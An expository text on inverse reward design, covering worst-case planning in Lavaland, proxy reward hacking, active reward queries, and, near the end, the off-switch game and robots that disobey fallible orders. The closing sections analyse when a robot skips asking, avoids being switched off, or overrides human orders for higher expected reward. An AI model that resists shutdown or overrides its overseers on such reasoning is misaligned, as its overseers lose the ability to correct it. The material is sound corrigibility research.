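In a small version of the problem, the training map has a dirt route of six steps and a shortcut of four, two of them on grass. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the true penalty for a grass square is 0, 1 or 3, with equal prior probability. Alice can write a penalty of 0 or 3, and Rob plans perfectly for whichever she writes. She writes 3, so Rob takes the dirt route, for a total reward of −6 whatever the true penalty is. If she had written 0, Rob would have taken the shortcut, for a total of −4 minus twice the true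 penalty.

With β = 0.5, the posterior is 0.163, 0.303 and 0.534, the same as the coffee robot's after it watched a person take the long way once. This result doesn't depend on the number 3 specifically. If Alice's options had been 0 and 2 and she had written 2, Rob would have taken the same route and ended up with the same posterior.

The set of possible proxies does matter. If Alice can choose between 0, 2 and 3, two of her three options send Rob along the dirt, so picking one of them is weaker evidence, and the probability of a true penalty of 3 drops from 0.53 to 0.46.

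### Two ways round the normalising constant

With many features, nobody can compute Z̃(w). MCMC sampling doesn't avoid the problem, because Z̃(w) changes with w and so does not cancel, unlike the total over all candidate rewards. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Each term of Z̃(w) also requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do under that term's proxy reward.

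One approximation draws N weight vectors at random, plans for each of them in the training environment and stores the resulting feature totals φ₀, …, φ_{N−1}. It then uses

Ẑ(w) = exp(β wᵀφ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β wᵀφᵢ),

where φ_w is the behaviour that is best under the candidate w itself. Some copies of the paper print the opening term without its exponential. It needs one, since all the terms stand for the same kind of quantity, and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, prints the formula as above. The researchers added this term because it improved the results. The thesis suggests a reason: the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under w than φ_w. The stored behaviours can serve every candidate, but each new candidate still costs one round of planning.

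The other approximation replaces the possible proxies with the possible trajectories:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ )^β.

The likelihood then becomes p^β, where p is the probability of a single demonstration with feature totals φ̃ under the maximum-entropy model of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). So Rob works out what it would do in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on them. The better Rob thinks Alice is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts. In the grass example, with β = 0.5, Rob counts half a demonstration, and the posterior is 0.169, 0.346 and 0.485, which is fairly close to the exact answer.

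### Why the lava weight keeps its prior

Rob's reward now has a third feature, the number of lava squares Rob crosses, whose weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The training map contains no lava.

1. Every trajectory in training has a lava total of 0, whatever route Rob takes.
2. The lava entry of φ̃ is therefore 0, and the lava weight drops out of wᵀφ̃.
3. It also drops out of every term of Z̃(w), because all the other proxies would have sent Rob across the same map.
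4. Two candidates that differ only in their lava weight therefore give Alice's proxy the same likelihood.
5. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior.

There are now nine candidates. The three with a grass penalty of 3 each have a probability of 0.178, and summing over the grass penalties gives each lava weight a probability of one third. With a higher β, Rob would learn more about grass but nothing about lava, because even a perfect designer has no reason to get the lava weight right if it makes no difference to the behaviour she checks.

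This is another case of partial identifiability, and here it is useful. A robot that takes the proxy literally uses whatever lava weight it contains, which might be 0 because Alice never thought about lava. Rob instead treats that weight as uninformative about the true reward for lava.

### From doubt to caution

Knowing this doesn't help if Rob then plans for the average reward. Suppose the test map has a straight route of six steps, two of them across lava, and a detour of ten steps on dirt. The detour is worth −10. The straight route is worth −26, −6 or +14, depending on the lava weight. Its average is −6, which is higher than −10, so Rob drives through the lava.

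Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. They draw a set of weight vectors wᵢ from the posterior and look for the trajectory

ξ\* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ).

The straight route now scores −26 and Rob takes the detour. In this version a single sample has to serve for the whole trajectory. The other version takes the minimum separately at every time step:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ Σₜ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(sₜ).

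For example, suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of swamp, and there are just two samples. One gives lava −10 and swamp +5, and the other gives lava +5 and swamp −10. The two squares add −5 under either sample, so that is also the minimum over the whole trajectory. If we take the minimum at each step instead, they add −20. A robot that could take a detour with a total reward of −8 would cross if it used the whole-trajectory minimum and take the detour if it used the per-step minimum.

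Taking the minimum per step is more pessimistic, but it works better with few samples. Suppose lava is terrible in a tenth of the posterior and swamp, independently, is terrible in a tenth of it. If Rob draws 40 samples, there is a 97 per cent chance that both dangers turn up somewhere among them. The chance that both turn up in the same sample, which the trajectory-wide version requires, is only 33 per cent. The per-step version also makes planning easier, because each square gets one fixed pessimistic reward. The trajectory-wide worst case depends on the whole route, so the planner cannot score squares separately, and the researchers use linear programming instead.

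The robot also becomes more cautious as it draws more samples. The lowest score among 20 samples lies, on average, near the 5th percentile of the posterior, and the lowest among 200 lies near the 0.5th percentile. Because a bell-shaped prior sets no lower limit on the lava weight, drawing more samples keeps making lava look worse.

Filan objected that a robot should maximise expected utility rather than plan for the worst case, and Hadfield-Menell replied that caution makes up for something missing from the prior. We know that the failures a designer overlooks can be catastrophic, but under a symmetric prior, lava is only as plausible as a magic carpet that carries the robot to the gold. Filan pointed out that heavier tails would not fix this if they were symmetric, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra weight has to be on bad outcomes. In the example, a prior of 60 per cent on −10 and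 10 per cent on +10 makes the straight route worth −16 on average, so Rob goes round even without a worst-case planner. Hadfield-Menell defended the worst-case planner on the grounds that it saves the designer from having to specify such a prior precisely.

### Worst compared with what?

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely, and that it took a long time to find out why. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change which trajectory an agent chooses, so the posterior doesn't constrain that constant, and it drifts during MCMC sampling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for both the exact posterior and the maximum-entropy approximation, showing that the posterior stays the same when all the features in the training environment are shifted by a constant.

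Suppose we draw two samples in the lava example. Under sample A lava is harmless, so the straight route is worth −6 and the detour −10. Under sample B lava is terrible, and the routes are worth −26 and −10. If Rob plans for the worst case, he takes the detour. But if the constant in sample B rises by 100, its routes are worth 74 and 90. The detour is still better by 16 under sample B, but sample A is now the worst case for both routes, so Rob drives into the lava. Averaging over the samples avoids this problem, because the constant raises the average value of both routes equally.

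The remedy is to choose a reference and subtract from each sample's scores the score cᵢ that it gives to this reference:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ minᵢ ( wᵢᵀφ(ξ) − cᵢ ).

If the detour is the reference, it scores 0 under both samples, while the straight route scores +4 under A and −16 under B, with or without the drift. Rob therefore takes the detour. If the straight route is the reference, it scores 0, while the detour scores −4 under A and +16 under B. The detour's worst case is −4, so Rob drives into the lava. With two options, the robot abandons the reference only if the alternative scores higher under every sample. Someone therefore has to choose in advance which route the robot takes when the samples disagree.

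The paper tries three references. The first is the starting state, which inclines the robot to stay put when the samples disagree. The second is the behaviour φ̃ from training, which makes the robot fall back on that behaviour. The third sets cᵢ to log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ, so the score equals the log probability of the trajectory under the maximum-entropy model. This favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

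Before the main experiments, the researchers compared the six combinations of reference and minimum. Taking the minimum per time step made the biggest difference and was much more robust, which they attributed to the sampling problem described above. The training behaviour was the best reference, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that Rob could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also leaves these choices open.

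### Lavaland

The main experiments take place in a gridworld called Lavaland, where Rob moves in four directions over targets, grass, dirt and lava. A program generates the maps and tends to group squares of the same kind. Training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps are 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers counted how often Rob entered a lava square in the test maps. They compared a robot that follows the proxy literally with two that use inverse reward design, one for each approximation of the normalising constant.

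In the side-effects experiment, Rob has an indicator feature for each terrain, including lava. Robots using either version of inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot, as expected, because the lava weight was untested and their planner assumed the worst case.

In the reward-hacking experiment, Rob has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree in training. In the test maps, one sensor registers lava as a target and the other registers it as grass. According to the thesis, the proxy relies on the sensor that registers lava as a target, so a robot that takes the proxy literally heads for the lava if the lava is closer than the real target.

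Suppose Alice's proxy gives the target indicator of that sensor a weight of 10 and ignores the other sensor. In training both indicators switch on together, so only the sum of their weights matters, and weights of 0 and 10 would have worked just as well. At a real target, every split that sums to 10 gives Rob a reward of 10. On lava, a split of 0 and 10 gives Rob no reward for reaching a target, and it incurs whatever penalty is attached to the other sensor's grass indicator. Rob therefore goes to the target that both sensors recognise. The example of the woman and her laptop also involved correlated features, but that robot could represent only one of them. Rob can represent both, so it can detect that they always occurred together in training. In this experiment too, inverse reward design led Rob into lava less often than following the proxy did.

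Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say themselves that these tests are unrealistic, because a designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to build an indicator for it. In the harder experiments, Rob doesn't observe the terrain type. It sees 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. The designer has in mind a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and can specify it in two ways:

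- **Raw observations.** The researchers sampled 1,000 observations of the three known terrains and fitted a linear reward to the 50 numbers.
- **Classifier features.** They trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels.

With raw observations, the results essentially matched those of the easier experiments, and Rob avoided lava without having a feature for it. Ignoring noise, the three known terrains are three points in a 50-dimensional space. Many linear rewards give the same values at these points but different values for lava, unless lava is a weighted sum of the three. Some of these rewards give lava a very low value, so the worst-case planner avoids it.

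With classifier features, all the methods entered lava more often. The classifier has to give lava one of its three labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because its planning uses these labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. It therefore has to both find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward is.

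The results show that the inference and the planner work together as intended on small maps. The main measure only counts runs that touch lava, so it doesn't show how much reward the robot gave up by being cautious. A robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. No person designed any of the rewards. The proxies were random in the easier experiments and came from the fixed values above in the harder ones.

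### When terrain is a colour

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In their example, a version of Lavaland that codes terrain as RGB values, the hypothesis space would probably contain nothing close to the true reward.

An example with one feature shows what goes wrong. Suppose Rob sees only the brightness of a square, which is 0 for grass, 0.5 for lava and 1 for dirt, and Rob's reward for the square is w times its brightness. Alice's proxy makes Rob prefer dirt to grass in training, so the plausible values of w are all positive.

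| Reward | Grass | Lava | Dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| w = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| w = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True reward | 0 | −10 | 1 |

Suppose Rob has to choose between two equally long routes, one with two squares of grass and the other with two squares of lava, and dirt everywhere else. Each candidate scores the lava route higher by exactly w, so the lava route's worst score is also higher, and the cautious planner drives through the lava just as the literal one does. Changing the reference doesn't help, because subtracting cᵢ changes both routes' scores by the same amount. Rob would still prefer an all-dirt route of the same length, so Rob avoids the lava only where such a route exists.

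Drawing more samples does not help either, because worst-case planning protects a robot only from dangers that at least one candidate reward function accounts for, and no value of w makes lava the worst terrain. A negative weight would make grass the best and dirt the worst, with lava still in between. More evidence that dirt is better than grass only makes Rob more confident in a positive weight, in line with Berk's theorem.

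If Rob also had an indicator for lava, the indicator's weight would keep its prior distribution, so some samples would give lava a very low reward and the same planner would avoid it. Alice's proxy and the training map would be the same, and lava would be just as new. But Rob would treat lava as unknown instead of as something halfway between grass and dirt, as it does with brightness alone.

The paper doesn't work out the RGB version, but this is easy to do from the colours on its maps, where targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. In RGB, pure yellow is pure red plus pure green, so under a linear reward, lava's reward must equal the target's minus the grass's. With the values from the hidden-terrain experiment, that is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2, which is higher than the target's reward. Lava is also worth more than the target under every other candidate reward function that gives the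 target a positive reward and grass a negative one.

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), which also infers a reward by IRL, makes a similar distinction. In discrete environments, misspecified features do no harm if each possibility has its own indicator, but in continuous ones the quality of the inferred reward depends on the features. Its method still beat the baseline with two or five added features whose true weight was zero. Extra features cause a different problem in inverse reward design, because each one can add another untested weight that a worst-case planner must guard against. If every square had its own indicator, training would teach Rob nothing about new squares, and it would be as suspicious of all of them as of lava. Using brightness as a feature causes the opposite problem, because Rob can then draw conclusions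 about terrain it has no evidence about.

### Good surprises and bad designers

Even with suitable features, worst-case planning avoids good surprises along with bad ones. If the unknown squares in the earlier example are worth +10 each, the straight route is worth 14, and Rob gives up 24 by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued the idea. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a robot ask about features that a person's teaching has left underspecified, but it still assumes a linear reward and a given set of candidate features.

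The human model is another weak point, even when the hypothesis space contains the true reward. It assumes that designers make random mistakes and that worse proxies are less likely. Real designers may make the same mistake every time. Suppose Alice's true penalty for grass is 3, but she only checks how quickly Rob arrives, so she writes 0 and is happy when it takes the shortcut. With β = 0.5, Rob gives the true penalty a probability of 9 per cent. With β = 2, this falls to 0.02 per cent, because Rob treats her as a skilled designer who would have noticed the damage to the grass.

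Even a small systematic error in a proxy reward can lead to a much worse policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests some proxies that match the true reward except for a bonus on three state-action transitions. The researchers made the bonus large enough to cause trouble, and the best policies for three such proxies ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles by true reward. The paper corrects the proxy using people's preferences between trajectories, which provide evidence that doesn't come from the designer's own reward function.

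## Learning from several proxy rewards and from questions to the designer

A single proxy reward written for one training map leaves any weight that the map doesn't test at its prior. The designer can add evidence by writing more proxies or answering questions about them.

### One proxy for each environment

Designers usually look for one reward function that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment instead. If she writes proxies w̃₁, …, w̃_N for environments M₁, …, M_N, the posterior is

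P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N).

Each factor after the prior is the inverse reward design likelihood for one environment. Multiplying them assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward, so once we know what Alice wants, seeing her proxy for one map doesn't help us predict her proxy for the next. If she copies her first proxy and adjusts it, or makes the same mistake every time, the posterior counts the same evidence several times.

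The robot then plans for the average reward, because the aim is to make design easier rather than to make the robot cautious. Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to set reward weights with sliders for five gridworlds, and 60 more to do the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant designed both a separate reward for each environment and one joint reward for all of them. Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments, and participants rated it easier. Some of the reduction in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference alone, so the researchers also applied the inference to the joint reward. That reduced its regret in the gridworlds, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

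In three follow-up studies with 80 people each, the average gains were smaller, at 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. The method worked best when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains the joint problem was already easy, and with all five a single map was as hard as the whole set.

In all these studies, participants could express the true reward with the sliders they were given. They saw a trajectory that was optimal for a hidden reward and tried to reproduce it by setting sliders for the same features. The results show how well people can specify a reward when the sliders can represent it.

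### Two proxies that no candidate explains

Suppose Alice doesn't mind Rob crossing dry grass but wants a penalty of 3 for each square of wet grass he crosses, because he churns it up. Rob has only one feature for grass, wet or dry. On the first map, the grass is dry, and a shortcut across four squares of it saves two steps. Alice sets the grass penalty to 0, and Rob takes the shortcut. On the second map, the grass is wet, and a shortcut across two squares of it saves four steps. Alice sets the penalty to 3, and Rob goes around.

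Rob's candidates are penalties of 0, 1 and 3, with equal priors. He assumes that the designer could have written 0 or 3 on either map and that she is skilled, with β = 2.

| Candidate penalty | Probability of her dry-map proxy | Probability of her wet-map proxy | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.0003 | 0.00033 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.00032 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.000000002 | 0.982 | 0.000000002 | 0.000 |

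The posterior looks like ordinary uncertainty between the candidates 0 and 1, and under both of those Rob should cross the wet grass. But no candidate gives Alice's two proxies a joint probability above about 1 in 3,000, and dividing the products by their total hides this warning sign. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, say more generally that if evidence conflicts and every candidate fits some of it badly, normalising is likely to produce "garbage".

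A designer could have the robot raise an alarm when the total before normalising is very low. Unlike the check on the woman and her laptop, this one doesn't need a record of the missing feature, but it does depend on the maps and on β. If the shortcut saved two steps and crossed two grass squares on both maps, a penalty of 1 would make Alice indifferent and give her proxies a joint probability of 1 in 4, so Rob would mistake the contradiction for a lack of preference. At β = 0.5, the pair in the table has a probability of about 9 per cent under a penalty of 0, and Rob could attribute it to carelessness.

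Ratner and colleagues did not test such an alarm, and their participants were all copying a single representable reward, so only mistakes could have set it off. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did study contradictions, but they did so to make the robot less certain when two reward functions conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates the behaviour that each reward would produce, mixes the two in random proportions, and infers a reward that explains the mixture. They prove that following any reward from the resulting distribution earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

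One test of MIRD used a toy kitchen where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. If one reward favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough and then wait. MIRD was among the best methods at stopping one reward from overwhelming the other, although the robot sometimes did nothing. But making dough uses up the flour, so if both rewards are wrong and the person wants pasta, the robot can no longer make it. A variant that also considers new combinations of the two rewards' weights keeps the flour. Neither version adds features, so in the grass example a broader distribution might make Rob hesitate, but it would still contain no candidate reward that penalises only wet grass.

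### What a question is worth

A designer's final proxy mostly shows which behaviour she likes best. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Alice wants her robot to buy healthy food, and her proxy makes it buy carrots instead of eggs or cake. This doesn't show whether she thinks maltodextrin, an ingredient of the cake, is worse than fat. The robot can find out by asking her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make it buy the cake and one that would make it buy the fatty eggs. Her answer matters when another shop sells energy bars that contain both maltodextrin and the vitamin A she likes in carrots.

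The method scores each possible query, which is a set of proxies to choose from, by its expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − Σ P(w) H(answer | w).

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is how unpredictable the designer's answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the robot knew the true reward. Subtracting the second term removes the unpredictability that comes from her mistakes or indifference.

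On the earlier map, the shortcut saves two steps and crosses two grass squares. Suppose penalties of 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely a priori and β = 0.5. If Rob asks Alice to choose between proxies of 0 and 3, she picks 3 with probability 0.55, so her answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits. If Rob knew her penalty, 0.79 bits would remain on average. He therefore expects to learn 0.20 bits about her penalty from the question, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely candidates. If he instead offers two proxies that differ only in their lava weight, on a map without lava, both entropies are 1 bit and he learns nothing from her answer.

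The researchers compared two types of query. In a discrete query, Alice picks from a short list of complete reward functions. The program builds this list one proxy at a time from a pool it has already planned for, so it needs no further planning while she waits. In a feature query, she sets a few weights and the program fixes the rest.

They tested both with simulated designers in a flight-booking task with 100 flights and 20 features, and in a 10 × 10 gridworld with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Over 100 new environments, choosing queries this way led to less regret than ordinary inverse reward design. Large queries were better at first, but a series of small ones ended with much lower regret. Having the designer set two weights worked as well as having them choose from ten complete reward functions. The simulated designers erred exactly as the inference assumed, with β = 0.5 in both,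 so the tests don't show how well real designers would answer.

One experiment tests what happens when the true reward is outside the learner's hypothesis space. The simulated designer had a quadratic reward, which a weighted sum of the features cannot express. When the learner wrongly assumed that the reward was linear, its posterior became narrow but its regret in new environments stayed high. When its hypothesis space included quadratic rewards, feature queries worked well, even though the learner still offered the designer only linear proxies. The learner can therefore use proxies that are too simple to express the true reward, as long as its hypothesis space includes that reward.

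### Choosing the next environment

The robot can't learn anything about lava from questions about a map without lava, however many it asks. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* therefore collects environments the robot encounters in use and asks the designer about them in batches. She answers separately for each environment, since the reward that works best in one may not work best in another.

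In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot looks for informative environments before deployment. In each round, the designer writes a proxy and the robot updates its posterior. The robot then draws 64 possible environments at random, estimates how much a new proxy for each would reveal about the reward, and proposes the most informative one. The designer revises her proxy to work in that environment as well, or writes a new one for that environment alone.

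In He and Dragan's test, a simulated car merges into the left lane of a road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward has six features. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving they preferred, with no trajectory to copy. The environments the method proposed led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. In some of these environments, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without violating any of the criteria, so a search for rule violations would not have found these environments.

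A designer who watches a near miss may realise that a feature is missing. But the score isn't designed to find such cases, because it only measures how well an environment separates the existing candidates. He and Dragan assume that some setting of the weights produces the desired behaviour in every environment. Suppose a map has two equally long routes, each with four grass squares, and the grass is wet on one route and dry on the other. Alice would strongly prefer one route, but they tie under every penalty Rob considers. Rob would learn nothing about the penalty from her proxy for this map, so the map scores zero.

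If Alice notices the problem and adds a feature for wetness, the posterior can be recomputed over the larger space from all the proxies so far, as the paper's appendix explains. A candidate reward with penalties of 0 for dry grass and 3 for wet grass would give her two contradictory proxies a joint probability of 0.96. Her earlier proxies then become useful evidence again. The paper's experiments kept the same six features throughout, so they did not test this.

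### Questions chosen with the wrong model

An active learner uses its model both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions, so a wrong model does damage twice, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out. They analyse regression rather than reward learning. Let f\* be the true function, f̄ the closest one the model can express and f̂ the one it has learned. The average squared error in later use is then

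E(f̂ − f\*)² = E(f̄ − f\*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)].

No amount of data reduces the first term. The second is the error from not having found the best candidate, and the third adds to the total error if the first two errors point in the same direction. The choice of training data affects the second and third terms. Expected information gain doesn't measure whether the chosen questions resemble later use or which way the errors point. When Tang and colleagues added both to the score, predictions improved. A robot that picks its own questions also picks the mix of situations it learns from, and in the laptop example that mix determined whether the robot concluded that the woman wanted the laptop near or far.

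Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2026) score each question by its worst case, letting an imagined opponent distort the model's predictions up to a set limit. The best response is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before updating. This is the same tempering as before, and it never changes which candidate is ahead. The robust score is never higher than the ordinary one, so the map with one wet and one dry route still scores zero.

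### How much a fixed proxy has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must carry about the true reward before a highly capable agent can safely maximise the proxy. True rewards run from −1 to 1 and depend only on outcomes. An untrained agent that knows nothing about its environment achieves nothing useful but does little harm. A capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to suit that reward, and the paper assumes the resulting world is worth close to 0 to the designer. A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V†, which lies between the values these two agents achieve.

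Let V̄ be the average true reward that the second agent achieves with the best such uninformed choice of reward, and σ̄ its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over environments, for the outcome where this chance is highest. To reach V†, a proxy must carry at least

D( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 ) / p

bits of information about the true reward, where D is the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads. For example, if V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. The number is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify safe ones for something like a million eventualities. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits are available, some proxy does better than the harmless baseline if the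 agent optimises it weakly enough. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

The first theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about another. A second version lets similar outcomes share a reward within a group but keeps the groups independent. Inverse reward design, as applied in Lavaland, assumes nearly the opposite, because a few weights determine the reward of every trajectory. Fifty weights stored at 32 bits each take only 1,600 bits. The bound doesn't apply if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A reward as irregular as the theorem assumes can't be expressed with any short list of features, so it lies outside the hypothesis space.

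The theorem also requires that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment where the agent will act. A proxy that Alice wrote for an unrelated training map can meet this condition, but one tuned in mock living rooms built to resemble customers' homes probably doesn't.

The theorem can still apply to inverse reward design, even though the method does not maximise Alice's proxy directly. The posterior's average reward is itself a fixed reward function. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory's worst score across a fixed set of samples is one too. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, the same bound applies to a robot that maximises either one.

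When the designer answers a question before deployment by choosing between two proxies, the answer conveys at most one bit, so reaching 4 million bits would take at least 4 million questions. The theorem does not cover questions asked during use, because it assumes that the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continued learning to help but leave the analysis to future work. A robot that already knows its environment could ask only about outcomes it can reach, and so skip most of the million eventualities. It would still need candidate rewards that differ on what matters to Alice, or it would have no reason to ask.

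## A robot that must decide whether to obey an order or a shutdown command

If all of a robot's candidate rewards agree about what to do, it has no reason to question its designer and may have no reason to stop when she tells it to.

Researchers study this problem with assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. Unlike the demonstrator in ordinary IRL, who acts as if nobody were watching, she can choose actions partly to inform the robot, which acts while it is still learning. Both her orders and her attempts to switch the robot off then count as evidence about the reward.

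### An off switch the robot can disable

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the robot's uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In their game, the robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

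Suppose a robot is about to throw out a pile of papers on Alice's desk. Throwing them out is worth 4 to her if they are scrap and −2 if she still needs them, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. Keeping them is worth 0. If the robot throws them out without asking, the average value is 1. If it asks first, Alice agrees when the papers are scrap and refuses when she needs them, so the average value is 2.

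In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the human and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she allows exactly the actions worth at least 0, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being above 0 and some to U being below 0. This holds even for a very confident robot. If it is 99 per cent sure that the papers are scrap, acting is worth 3.94 and asking is worth 3.96.

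The proof requires Alice's decision to be related to U. If the robot expected her to press the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, so waiting could never be better than both.

Now suppose the robot has no feature for what is written on the papers. It is unsure only about how much Alice likes a clear desk, so it considers the values +4 and +1.

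| Values the robot considers | Acts at once | Asks, Alice never errs | Asks, Alice errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 or −2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| +4 or +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The robot in the top row asks as long as Alice errs less than a third of the time. The robot in the bottom row is uncertain about the reward, but throwing the papers out is not a mistake under either of its candidate rewards. It therefore expects Alice to approve, so asking cannot help, and any chance that she refuses by mistake makes asking worse than acting. The robot throws the papers out without asking. If Alice needs them, she loses 2, whereas she would have lost only 0.2 on average if the robot had asked.

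Suppose the robot asks anyway and could still carry on after she refuses. If she errs 10 per cent of the time whatever is at stake, a refusal is equally likely under both candidates, so the robot treats it as a slip and its probabilities don't change. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, mistaken refusals are more likely when less is at stake, so one refusal raises the probability of +1 from 50 to 94 per cent. More refusals bring that probability closer to 100 per cent, but the expected value of throwing out the papers never falls below 1. By contrast, if −2 is on the robot's list and she errs 10 per cent of the time, a single refusal lowers the expected value to −1.4, and the robot stops.

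Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. The subtracted term is the value that would be lost if the human overruled the robot at random. The paper uses β for a temperature. If β is instead an inverse temperature, the human approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)).

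At β = 1, if the robot's belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, the same as for +4 or −2, asking the human gives a gain of 0.60. If the belief has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5, the same as for +4 or +1, asking gives a loss of 0.13. The robot then prefers not to ask, even though its belief leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the action does harm. So when the human is fallible, giving harm some small probability isn't enough to make the robot ask.

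A robot can be right to ignore a fallible human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In a version of the game with a population of customers, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. A robot with more uncertainty deferred to the human more readily but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

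### Orders from a fallible supervisor

In the off-switch game, the robot's belief about the reward is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) had the robot learn the reward from the human's orders. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses what to do. They call this a supervision POMDP, a Markov decision process in which the robot cannot observe part of the state, here the weights of the reward. For most of the paper, they simplify it to a series of separate choices, where an action does not affect later situations.

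"Should Robots be Obedient?" defines the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward a robot earns compared with one that obeys every order. Suppose Alice chooses between options worth 2 and 0, with a rationality parameter of β = 0.5. She orders the worse one 27 per cent of the time, so she loses an average of 0.54 per choice if the robot always obeys. A robot that has learned her reward weights can ignore those orders.

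Their main theorem is that a robot that maximises reward under the mean of its posterior never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. This is because the first robot has already taken the latest order into account, and the ordered action is one of its options, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward. The two robots behave identically only if the human never errs. The more she errs, the more the first robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn from her orders what she wants.

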